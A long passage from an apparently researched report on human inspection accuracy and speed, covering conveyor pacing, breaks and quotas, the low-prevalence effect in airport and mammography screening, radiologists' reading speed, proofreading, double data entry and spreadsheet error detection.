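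If a factory adds a type of fault to the inspectors' checklist without slowing the line, it should expect them to miss more of the faults already on the list. The production figures wouldn't reveal the cause, because the line's recorded speed would be unchanged.

### Belt speed and spacing

Most of these experiments used still images, but on a conveyor the inspector's eyes also have to follow moving objects. Purswell and Hoag (1974), in *Strategies for Improving Visual Inspection Performance*, reviewed research on how item speed, item spacing, lighting and contrast affect inspectors. Items on most lines probably cross the inspector's view at 10 to 30 degrees per second, and performance changed little over that range. For an item passing 60 centimetres in front of the eyes, 30 degrees per second is about 31 centimetres per second. Above roughly 30 degrees per second, according to work that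 Embrey cites, the eyes can't catch a moving object in a single jump and need further corrections, which leaves less time for searching.

Viewing time has a separate effect on performance. Purswell and Hoag report that performance suffered significantly when people had a quarter of a second to view an item, but not when they had half a second. They suggest that half a second is probably adequate for simple tasks. It isn't a safe minimum for all tasks, because Schlegel and Beneke's students still improved when viewing time increased from half a second to one second on a display they had to search.

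Embrey concludes from several studies that wider spacing between items improves detection, but does not say by how much. At a constant belt speed, wider spacing also means fewer items per hour, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time to inspect each item. The number of items arriving per second is the belt speed divided by the spacing. A belt moving at 15 centimetres per second with items 15 centimetres apart delivers one item per second, and so does a belt moving at 60 centimetres per second with items 60 centimetres apart.

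The slower of these two belts is better for the inspector. If 90 centimetres of belt are visible, each item stays in view for six seconds on the slow belt but only 1.5 on the fast one. The inspector has an average of one second per item on either belt, but on the slow one they can spend three seconds on a doubtful item and hurry over its neighbours. The fast belt allows much less of this, and its items also move too quickly for the eyes to follow easily. A slow, crowded belt therefore gives the inspector some of the freedom of self-paced work, as long as they can keep track of which items they have checked.

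Arranging items regularly may help inspectors on machine-paced lines. In a study by Fox (1964) at the Royal Mint, inspectors did considerably better when coins came down the conveyor in a regular arrangement than when they were scattered. Fox thought that faulty coins stood out better against a regular pattern. Embrey points out that scattered coins may just take longer to search, while the conveyor limits the time available. An experiment by Williges and Streeter (1971) gives some support to Embrey's explanation. People looked for pinholes in 600 transparent discs, and a regular arrangement helped when the pace was fixed but made no significant difference overall.

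### Long spells on the line

A belt keeps moving at the same speed when the inspector's attention slips. Purswell and Hoag cite production-floor data on metal parts in which inspection errors varied between 5.3% and 12.0% within two hours. They also work through a schedule using factory data, in which inspectors detect 85% of defects in the first half hour after a break and 60% after that. Under the usual shift, with two breaks and lunch, an inspector works for 450 minutes. A five-minute break after every half hour would cut this to 395 minutes but keep detection at 85% throughout.

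At a fixed 12 parts a minute, the inspector with more breaks checks 12% fewer parts. Average detection rises from 67% to 85%, however, so this inspector finds about 12% more defects in total. Purswell and Hoag calculate that the extra breaks increase the number of batches an inspector can clear only if detection would otherwise fall below 71%. (Their calculation enlarges the sample from each batch to make up for misses.)

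Detection will fall this far in some jobs but not in others. Embrey describes an experiment by Belt (1971) in which the same people did worse over time on an abstract monitoring task but kept up their performance on a realistic inspection task, apparently because they found it more motivating. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection.

### Daily quotas

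A quota sets a pace without a machine. An inspector who must check 4,800 items in an eight-hour shift has an average of six seconds for each, the same as an inspector on a line that delivers 600 items an hour. *The effects of per-lot and per-item pacing on inspection performance* (Garrett, Melloy and Gramopadhye, 2001) compared a time limit on each item, which is roughly how the line sets the pace, with a time limit on a whole batch. A daily quota is roughly a batch limit in which the batch is a day's work.

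Under the quota, an inspector can spend less time on simple items and more on complicated ones. In the earlier example, the inspector could find 77% of the defects this way, compared with 72% on the conveyor. An inspector who received only complicated items all day would have no simple ones to take time from, and would find 45% of the defects under either system.

Quotas also let delays build up. Suppose the inspector loses an hour to a meeting but works at the usual six-second average until the last hour. That leaves 1,200 items for the last hour, or three seconds each. Even if the inspector divides the time among them in the best way, detection in that hour drops to about 61%. On a conveyor line, lost time is made up like this only if someone turns up the speed.

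Under a very tight quota, an inspector can find the most defects by spending all the time on simple items and passing the complicated ones unchecked. In the example, this happens when the average time per item falls below about 1.15 seconds, and half of the items would then go through uninspected. At an average of one second, this approach would find 43% of all defects, compared with 36% if every item got equal time.

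Inspectors may also gain from stopping a search early if they can go home or earn a bonus once they meet a quota. On a conveyor, though, hurrying over one item doesn't bring the next one sooner. Setting a quota by timing how fast people normally work is risky, because they may already be cutting some searches short. According to *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*, standard work-measurement techniques make it hard to choose a speed for visual inspection, but the data needed for a search model are easy to measure.

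## X-ray screening of bags and patients, where targets are rare

Faults are far more common in most laboratory tests of inspection than at work. Half of the images that Ghylin and colleagues showed to airport screeners contained a bomb, but a working screener may go a whole career without seeing a real one. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Detection rates measured in tests with many targets are therefore likely to be higher than those at work.

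### Missing what seldom appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in displays somewhat like those baggage screeners view. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did. In some other experiments, untrained people missed at least 40% of the targets when no more than 10% of displays contained one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

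The number of missed targets still falls as targets become rarer. At the 2005 miss rates, 10,000 displays would produce 350 misses at 50% prevalence and 30 at 1%. But an employer who assumed the 7% miss rate at 50% prevalence would also hold at 1% would expect only seven.

Decades earlier, Harris (1968) and Fox and Haslegrave (1969) had both found that factory inspectors caught a smaller share of defects when defects were less common. Psychologists studying vigilance had found something similar in people watching for brief signals, who can miss one through a moment's inattention. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, so a lapse of attention is a less obvious explanation for a missed target.

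The most extreme data come from the phone game Airport Scanner, in which players look for forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. Of 78 types of forbidden item, 30 appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The relationship was logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

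Players of a phone game are not trained screeners, and some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, the data suggest that detection depends on how often each type of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. A checker who finds common errors all day may still often miss a kind that turns up once a year.

### Stricter judgement and earlier quitting

A leading explanation, from Wolfe and Van Wert, is that searchers adjust two thresholds when targets are rare. They demand more evidence before calling something a target, and they lower their *quitting threshold*, so they search for less time before deciding that nothing is there.

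Both adjustments can be sensible. The checker in the first section's example had a d′ of about 2.9. If half of the items are faulty, this checker makes the fewest mistakes with a criterion halfway between the two curves, and misses about 7% of the faulty items. If only 1% are faulty, the checker makes the fewest mistakes with a criterion so strict that it misses about 56% of them. In a batch of 10,000, the strict criterion produces 56 misses and about 12 false alarms, while the halfway criterion would produce 7 misses and about 730 false alarms.

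The strict criterion is wrong for airport security because missing a bomb is much worse than searching a harmless bag. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the halfway criterion would be best again, even at 1% prevalence.

Similar logic explains why screeners quit earlier when targets are rare. Suppose a screener's mean search time, τ, is six seconds and they recognise any target they come upon. They stop when the chance that the bag contains a target has fallen to 0.5%. If half of the bags contain a target, they stop after about 32 seconds and miss 0.5% of the targets. If 1% of bags contain one, they stop after about four seconds and miss half of the targets. In both cases, 0.5% of the bags they pass contain a target.

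The two adjustments affect the speed-accuracy curve differently. A stricter criterion lowers the detection ceiling, c, because the checker now dismisses some targets that they have looked at. Quitting early leaves the curve where it was but moves the checker to a point further down it. Suppose τ is six seconds, the ceiling is 95%, and the checker normally spends 12 seconds on each item:

| | Seconds per item | Ceiling | Detection rate | Half-detection rate |
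|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common errors | 12 | 95% | 82% | 803 an hour |
| Rare errors, earlier quitting | 7 | 95% | 65% | 803 an hour |
| Rare errors, stricter criterion | 12 | 75% | 65% | 546 an hour |

The two checkers facing rare errors have the same detection rate but need different remedies. The early quitter's rate would return to 82% with the full 12 seconds of searching, but doubling the strict checker's time to 24 seconds would raise that checker's rate only to 74%.

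There is evidence for both mechanisms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, reports that searchers look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. Searchers also seem to learn when to quit from how quickly they usually find a target. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, experimenters secretly inserted a target into a display partway through the search. When they inserted it earlier, people found targets sooner and also gave up on displays without a target up to 25% sooner.

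Slowing people down hasn't solved the problem of missed rare targets. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering too quickly, but miss rates stayed fairly high. A stricter criterion for reporting a target would explain this, though some people may have waited before starting to search.

### Targets that people saw but failed to report

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, offered a simpler explanation. After pressing the key for "absent" hundreds of times, people may press it again out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Half of them could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of targets each group missed:

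| Displays with a tool | No correction allowed | Correction allowed, first answers | Correction allowed, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The participants corrected many of their misses without being told they had made a mistake, so they must have seen those tools. In the group that could not make corrections, people also slowed down after missing a rare target, as if they knew they had made an error.

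This experiment shows how misleading a signal detection analysis can be. In the group without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70% at the highest prevalence to 0.06% at the lowest. Together with the miss rates, these figures imply a d′ of about 3.7 in both conditions and a much stricter criterion when tools were rare. It looks like a textbook case of people demanding more evidence, but many of the misses may have been slips of the finger. (The false alarm rates rest on only six or seven false alarms each, so the calculation is rough.)

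When people could correct themselves, final miss rates in Fleck and Mitroff's study rose from 4% to 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect misses under these conditions, but a group of ten people is too small to rule out a real increase.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then allowed corrections in a search of realistic luggage images, and people still missed more targets when targets were rare. The results probably differ because a hammer is obvious among toys and birds once someone looks at it, whereas a weapon in an X-ray may overlap other objects and be hard to recognise. A correction key helps only if the searcher realises they made a mistake. Hasty responses probably explain much of the effect in quick searches for obvious targets, but less of it in real screening.

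### Radiologists and screeners at work

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their results applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image and so have little reason to answer automatically. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the regular workload of 14 breast radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case was out of place.

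The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable.

The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), though this difference could be due to chance. A stricter criterion alone would not easily explain both this drop and the rise in misses. If we treat each group as a single reader, a criterion shift large enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses only from 12% to about 17%. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, but 50 cases of each kind are too few to be sure.

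The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have worked against the result. But people who know they are being tested may also read more slowly, which would have helped the radiologists find more cancers.

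Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Their measure of accuracy combines performance across all possible criteria, so it cannot detect a change in the criterion. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence as expected if their criterion had shifted. A radiologist can remain just as good at ranking scans from least to most suspicious and still send fewer patients with cancer for further tests.

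Training does not seem to protect people from the effect. Researchers have found it in US airport screeners and in specialists who examine cervical smears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

Across the 62 comparisons, people's criterion for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished. In addition, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

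### When rarity makes people see more targets

In some tasks, people respond to rarity in the opposite way. Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items, shown one at a time, into categories that shade into each other. As one category became rarer, people began to include in it borderline items they had previously left out. The researchers called this *prevalence-induced concept change*. As quality improved, an inspector who drifted this way would miss fewer real defects but reject more good products.

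Whether rare targets make people stricter or more inclusive seems to depend on feedback. Lyu and colleagues found that sorters became stricter if they learned after each answer whether they were right, and more inclusive if they didn't. Feedback repeatedly confirms that "nothing there" was correct, while a checker without it may begin to wonder, after a long run of "nothing there" answers, whether they are overlooking something.

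Unlike people who sort items, people who search seldom become more inclusive when targets are rare, even without feedback. In recent studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, people became stricter when they received feedback and showed no reliable shift when they didn't. The same happened in a simple search for a letter T among Ls, where the effect appeared in 106 people who received feedback after every answer but not in 98 who received none. Caruso and colleagues found the same tendency across the literature, with feedback after each item adding about one standard deviation to the shift. They suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the problem for workers who rarely hear whether they were right.

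That is some comfort, but perhaps not much, because Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still saw misses triple. They told people before each set whether targets would be common or rare, so people didn't need feedback to learn it. Radiologists also know that few of their patients have cancer. Misses seem to depend on whether the checker believes there are few errors to find, and most people learn that quickly about their own job.

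### Planted targets and other remedies

Many attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches in their 2007 experiments, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased the detection of rare targets was interrupting the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms. Other researchers used eye trackers to show people which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at, but this did not make them search more thoroughly or find more rare targets.

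Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets would work as well when scattered through the task as when shown in one burst. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another round, they did the same with 50 extra displays. About half of the students saw the extra displays in one burst, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students saw them scattered through the round, and all of them contained a T. After each extra display, the students learned whether they had been right.

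Both methods improved detection on the original displays by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed rare. The planted targets raised the overall share of displays with a target from 10% to 25% in the scattered version and to 17% in the other. A further experiment suggested that this increase, rather than the feedback, produced the benefit.

The improvement was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When students had to find both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes, but didn't make them inspect more items or relax their criterion. In the search model, this shortens τ for the planted kind of error and has little effect on τ for other kinds.

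This is a serious limitation for airports, many of which already use *threat image projection*, a system that adds fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards that they were fake. Airports use it mainly for training and for monitoring performance. If the benefit depends on how closely planted targets resemble real ones, regular practice on familiar guns may do little to help screeners find an unusual bomb, and their scores on planted images may overstate their chance of finding one.

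Planting targets also takes time when each one needs its own case. To raise the prevalence of cancer from 0.3% to 10%, a clinic would have to add about 108 planted cancers to every 1,000 real mammograms, giving radiologists about 11% more to read. Raising it to 1% would take only seven, but Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed 30% of cancers at that prevalence. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram.

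Misleading feedback can also help people find rare targets. When Schwark and colleagues told people they had missed targets on some displays that were actually empty, they found more of the real targets afterward. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses so much that the low-prevalence effect reversed and people reported cancer too readily. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) again found a benefit from false feedback, and also from people's own motivation to do the task well. But an employer would struggle to keep up the deception for long, and workers who discovered it might stop trusting honest feedback.

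*Errors in visual search* (2024) reports experiments suggesting that when targets are clearly visible, which ones people miss is almost entirely a matter of chance. Such misses may be hard to reduce without more time and attention. When targets are faint, people miss more of the same ones repeatedly.

### How fast radiologists read

In a malpractice case reported in 2020, lawyers used keystroke records to show that a radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT examination of a patient's head and neck. They argued that half a second per image was careless. But scanning the same body part in one-millimetre slices instead of five-millimetre slices produces five times as many images, with no more anatomy to check. Images per minute is therefore a poor measure of inspection rate. By one count, radiologists' workload rose from 2.9 images a minute in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010, but some of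 that increase may reflect thinner slices.

The clearest evidence that viewing time matters comes from laboratory tests in which researchers controlled how long readers could look at chest X-rays. Readers missed more cancers when they had one second or less than when they had four seconds or more. In some of these tests, they did as well in four seconds as with unlimited time. They noticed obvious cancers almost every time in a quarter of a second, and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked. This fits the search model, which predicts that accuracy rises steeply with viewing time and then levels off at a point that depends on how visible the cancer is. Radiologists ordinarily take longer than four seconds, partly because they are looking for many things besides cancer.

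A 2015 pilot study tested how faster reading affected accuracy on whole CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Five experienced radiologists each reported on 12 scans at their normal speed and on 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 reports at normal speed to 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five radiologists did worse.

These counts are not miss rates, since a scan may contain several major findings or none. They would fit the exponential model if each set of 60 scans had contained about 43 major findings, with radiologists missing 14% of them at normal speed and 37% at double speed. But many other curves would fit two data points. The study had five readers and used different scans at each speed, so it supports the idea that haste causes radiologists to miss findings but can't show how many misses to expect.

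Hurrying may also reduce false alarms, as it did with the alloy castings. In another experiment, 14 radiologists reported on 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed, and made fewer false positives under time pressure. Nearly all managed to report in half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept up that pace. Short experiments may therefore make fast reading look more sustainable than it is.

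Hospital records cover far more cases but are harder to interpret. Researchers examined almost three million cases from a company that reads scans remotely. Radiologists read an average of 13 examinations an hour on shifts with at least one significant error, and 11 an hour on shifts without one. Part of this gap would appear even if speed had no effect, because someone who reads more scans has more chances to make a mistake. But among shifts with an error, error rates were higher when volumes were larger, which is better evidence that a heavy workload reduces accuracy.

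A study of 254 errors by neuroradiologists classed about three quarters as failures to see something and the rest as failures to interpret it. The failures to see happened on shifts when the radiologist read about 6.0 cases an hour, compared with 5.0 for the errors of interpretation. Hurrying seems to impair radiologists' searching more than their judgement.

A smaller comparison found no link between speed and errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT scans with errors and 25.0 minutes on comparable scans without them. The times varied so much that a real difference of several minutes could easily have gone undetected. Like airport screeners' response times, the comparison can also hide the harm done by rushing, because difficult scans take longer and produce more errors.

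Session length may matter as well as speed. Elze, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) reanalysed six earlier studies in which groups of 8 to 22 people read between 27 and 100 cases in one sitting. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*, readers found a smaller share of abnormalities as the session went on in two of five datasets, and raised fewer false alarms in two. The largest change came in the longest session, a set of 100 chest CT scans for which the experimenters had limited the time per case.

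## Proofreaders and people who check typed data

A proofreader, unlike someone looking for a scratch or a tumour, already has a good idea of what should be there. Fluent readers use the sentence so far to anticipate the next word, which makes them faster but also makes it easy to read the expected word instead of the one on the page. They also don't look directly at every word. In the eye-tracking study *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues, 2014), people reading sentences for meaning skipped between 12 and 22% of the monitored words on the first pass, depending on the kind of word.

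Some errors in text are errors only in context, unlike a scratch on a plate, which is a fault wherever it lies. *Trial* is a correctly spelled word, but it is wrong in a sentence about runners training for a marathon on the "trial" behind the high school. To catch it, the proofreader has to understand the sentence and notice that the word doesn't fit.

### Misspellings and wrong words

Schotter and colleagues ran two experiments with 48 people in each. Everyone read 90 sentences for meaning and then proofread 90 more, 30 of which contained an error made by swapping two letters. In one experiment, the errors were non-words, such as *trcak* for *track*. In the other, they were real but wrong words, such as *trial* for *trail*, and in both experiments the proofreaders knew which kind to look for.

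| | Non-words | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 89% | 81% |
| Sound sentences flagged | 2% | 3–4% |
| Speed when reading for meaning | 327 words a minute | 304 words a minute |
| Speed when proofreading | 299 words a minute | 226 words a minute |

Proofreading took about 9% more time per word than ordinary reading when the errors were non-words, and about 35% more when they were wrong words. People looking for wrong words found fewer errors despite taking longer.

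Eye movements show where people spent the extra time. When people looking for non-words first read common words, they spent no longer than usual on them, but they spent about 12% longer on rare words, which are harder to tell from misspellings. People looking for wrong words slowed down on common words too. They also returned to 46% of the wrong words after moving past them, compared with 28% of the non-words in the other experiment. Readers can usually spot a non-word at once, but they may notice a wrong word only when it doesn't make sense with the rest of the sentence.

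A proofreader in a hurry would probably give up these second looks first, and so miss more wrong words than non-words. The experiments didn't test this, because everyone chose their own pace. They also don't show how many errors people would have noticed at their ordinary reading speed, because the sentences people read for meaning contained no errors.

The detection rates probably also overstate how accurate proofreaders are in ordinary work. A third of the sentences contained an error, each sentence fitted on one line, and a wrong answer displayed the word "INCORRECT!" for three seconds. Panko (2006) puts the usual detection rate for spelling errors at 75 to 90% in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*. The low-prevalence effect could lower this rate in a long manuscript with few errors.

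People can spend time on a page without reading it. When readers' minds wander, their eyes keep moving along the lines, but how common a word is has little or no effect on how long they look at it. A proofreader in this state would use up the allotted time and find very few errors, and a supervisor who only timed the work would not notice the problem.

### Familiar text

In experiments, people proofread text written by someone else better when they were familiar with it, although writers often hear that they know their own work too well to proofread it. Levy (1983) found that people detected more spelling errors within a time limit when they had become familiar with a passage. *Proofreading familiar text* removed a possible flaw in those experiments and found that people were faster and more accurate with familiar passages. Readers who know what a passage means may have more attention left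 for the letters. In the search model, familiarity would shorten the mean search time, τ.

Writers know their own text far better than someone who has read it a few times, so these results may not carry over to them. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) nevertheless cites proofreading research by Daneman and Stainton (1993) as evidence against the belief that people are bad at catching their own errors. Panko adds an exception from the psychologist James Reason, who found that people have trouble recognising their own omissions and misdiagnoses. A writer who has misunderstood a subject will probably misunderstand it again on rereading, however slowly they read, which is a good reason to bring in another reader but has little to do with typing errors.

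### Checking typed data against paper

People who type questionnaire answers or medical records into a computer can check their entries against the paper originals by eye, or they can use *double entry*, which means typing everything a second time and having a program flag any differences. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to visual checking, double entry or typing the data once with no check. Each student entered 30 data sheets.

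The visual checkers left 2,958% more errors than the double-entry group, or about 31 times as many. A ratio that large is possible even if visual checking catches most errors, because a method that catches 69% of errors leaves 31 times as many as one that catches 99%. The stronger evidence against visual checking is that it was not significantly better than typing the data once without checking. Because of the remaining errors, two thirds of the visual checkers got the wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of a questionnaire's consistency, and some were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

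Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015), in *Double Entry*, compared four methods using errors they had planted in 20 sheets of 26 entries each. They randomly assigned 101 students to double entry, visual checking, reading the paper aloud while looking at the screen, or looking at the screen while a partner read the paper aloud. The table compares each method with double entry:

| | Time taken | Errors left |
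|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 100% | 1 |
| Reading aloud alone | 75% | 2.0 times as many |
| Visual checking | 69% | 2.4 times as many |
| Partner reading aloud | 63% | 4.7 times as many |

The slower the method, the fewer errors it left. Each row describes a different task, though, so the rows don't form a single speed-accuracy curve, and extra time alone probably doesn't explain the advantage of double entry. If visual checkers found 60% of the errors and could recognise all of them, then under the exponential search model, giving them the 45% more time that double entry took would cut the errors left from 40% to about 26%, a reduction of a third. Double entry left 58% fewer errors than visual checking. The same extra time would achieve that reduction only if the visual checkers were already finding about 86% of the errors.

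Double entry works mainly because the typist doesn't have to notice errors. If the original entry is wrong and the new one is right, the program flags the difference. An error escapes this comparison only if the typist makes the same mistake again. The method fails at the next step, when the typist corrects the mismatches. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) tested 412 students and again found double entry by far the most accurate method. Whenever students using it left errors, they had made the two sets of entries match each other instead of the paper, sometimes adding new errors. The researchers suggest having a new person correct the mismatches.

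Having a partner read aloud was the fastest method and the least accurate. This may be because the partner sets the pace, as a conveyor does. In an earlier comparison, Kawado and colleagues (2003) also found that double entry detected more errors (69.0%) than reading aloud with a partner (39.9%).

Double entry can't correct a mistake on the paper form. If a patient wrote the wrong year of birth, two careful typists will both copy it, and the program will flag it only if it falls outside the permitted range.

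### Spreadsheets and the effect of more time

Checking a spreadsheet combines proofreading with working out what each formula ought to do. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students working alone looked for eight seeded errors and found 63% of them. They had to work for the full 45 minutes. Panko later reported that another group, who could stop when they felt they had done all they could, took 32 minutes on average and found 52%.

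This is the most direct evidence on speed from any of these tasks, but it is weak. The difference is less than one error per student. Panko doesn't report assigning students to the groups at random, and students who could leave early chose their own times. Even so, the result suggests that people stop checking while there are still errors they could find.

Two data points are also too few to show where detection would level off. With a ceiling of 100% and a τ of 45 minutes, the search model predicts that students would find 63% in 45 minutes and 51% in 32. With a ceiling of 75% and a τ of 25 minutes, the predictions are 63% and 54%. Both pairs of predictions are close to Panko's results. But at 90 minutes, the model predicts 86% detection with the first settings and 73% with the second, so an employer deciding whether to double the checking time would learn little from these data.

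None of these studies produced a speed-accuracy curve like the one for oranges. Levy set a time limit but was studying the effect of familiarity, and Schotter and colleagues recorded speeds people chose for themselves. The other detection rates were each measured at a single pace, which the published summaries often omit.

After working alone, Panko's students met in groups of three, and the groups reported 83% of the errors. The meetings turned up no new errors. The groups only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found. If all the errors had been equally easy to find and the students had missed them independently, pooling would have caught about 95%. The shortfall suggests that some errors were hard for nearly everyone to find, though it can't show whether finding them required more time or more knowledge.

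### Which errors people find

Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, seeded a spreadsheet with 42 errors and gave it to 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students. They compared the results with those of 228 students whom Howe and Simkin (2006) had tested on a very similar spreadsheet:

| Errors corrected or detected | Professionals | Students | Howe and Simkin's students |
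|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and other clerical errors | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| Breaches of company rules | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Data entry errors | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Formula errors | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| All errors | 72% | 58% | 67% |

The professionals were both faster and more accurate than the students, as often happens when people differ in skill. They took 28 minutes on average, and the students took 36. Their advantage was largest for formulas and company rules and small for data entry errors, which suggests that experience helps most when recognising an error requires some understanding. An earlier experiment, by Galletta and colleagues in 1993, found less benefit from expertise. Participants found 56% of the errors on average. Qualified accountants did slightly better than business students, while experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found almost exactly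 the same share of errors.

The detection rate for a type of error depends on whether the checkers think such errors are worth reporting. This accounts for the biggest difference in the table, which has little to do with time or knowledge. Howe and Simkin had warned their students that there might be spelling errors, and the students found two thirds of them. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in spelling, and most of the professionals thought it irrelevant.

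Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells people selected and for how long. People who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and the share of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. Some of this relationship is automatic, because editing a cell counted as inspecting it. Still, the result fits the idea that checkers miss many errors because they never look at them properly.

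Some people looked at an error and still missed it. One formula gave a spending limit of 7,000, but the limit in the spreadsheet's instructions was 70,000. Nearly all the professionals visited the cell twice. Those who corrected it spent 14 seconds there on the first visit and 12 on the second, and those who missed the error spent only slightly less time. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students, although with 13 professionals the difference may be due to chance. Bishop and McDaid suspect that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they overlooked the wrong number, a mistake much like reading the expected word instead of the printed one.

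Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe an experiment by Anderson (2004) with an even wider spread. Its 65 participants averaged almost seven years of spreadsheet experience but found only 37% of 15 seeded errors. Their detection rate was 58% for a variable missing from a formula, 55% for the number 25 typed instead of the cell reference C25, 15% for a number stored as text, and 2% for a year-2000 date problem. Software tools flagged the number stored as text 82% of the time, but the missing variable only 18% of the time.

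### Errors that need time and errors that need knowledge

No experiment has given the same proofreaders more time and recorded the improvement for each type of error. Indirect evidence suggests that more time should help most with errors that checkers would recognise if they looked properly, such as misspellings, copying slips, and wrong words in sentences they understand. With enough time, checkers should catch a high proportion of these errors, and most misses should come from looking too briefly or not at all.

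Checking grammar is different when the reader doesn't know the rules. Aurigemma and Panko cite an experiment in which students who used a grammar checker wrote less grammatical papers than students who didn't, because they often accepted its bad suggestions. The software found possible errors for them, but they didn't know enough grammar to judge its suggestions.

Planning errors are even harder to detect, because a formula based on the wrong method looks exactly as intended, while a mistyped formula often looks odd. An omission, such as leaving out one of a company's ten main costs, may leave no trace at all. Anderson's participants did well with missing variables, but a gap in one formula is easier to see than a cost that appears nowhere. People who seed errors tend to choose simple ones, so tests can easily underrepresent these problems. However, when Aurigemma and Panko had people inspect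 spreadsheets with naturally occurring errors, detection rates were comparable to those for seeded errors.

Checkers sometimes find an error but fail to fix it correctly. One of Bishop and McDaid's formulas referred to the wrong cell on another sheet. Of the professionals, 38% corrected it and another 46% noticed the problem but made the wrong correction. Counting only successful corrections would give a detection rate of 38% for this error instead of 84%.

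Checking more slowly has a limited effect when a text contains types of error that the checker often fails to recognise. For example, a manuscript might have 60 typing errors and 40 factual errors, and its checker might recognise every typing error but only a quarter of the factual ones. If τ is one minute per page for both types, the checker finds 44 errors at one minute per page, about 60 at two, and only 70 with unlimited time. The half-detection rate, at which the checker finds 50 of the 100 errors, is about 48 pages an hour, and about 43 of those 50 are typing errors.

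A checker who can look things up isn't limited to what they already know. The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study caught 85% of the breaches of company rules, and their instructions included rules to check against. But looking things up takes time, often a lot of it. If each page of the manuscript contained ten factual statements and each took two minutes to verify, the checker would get through fewer than three pages an hour.

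## Software engineers inspecting code line by line

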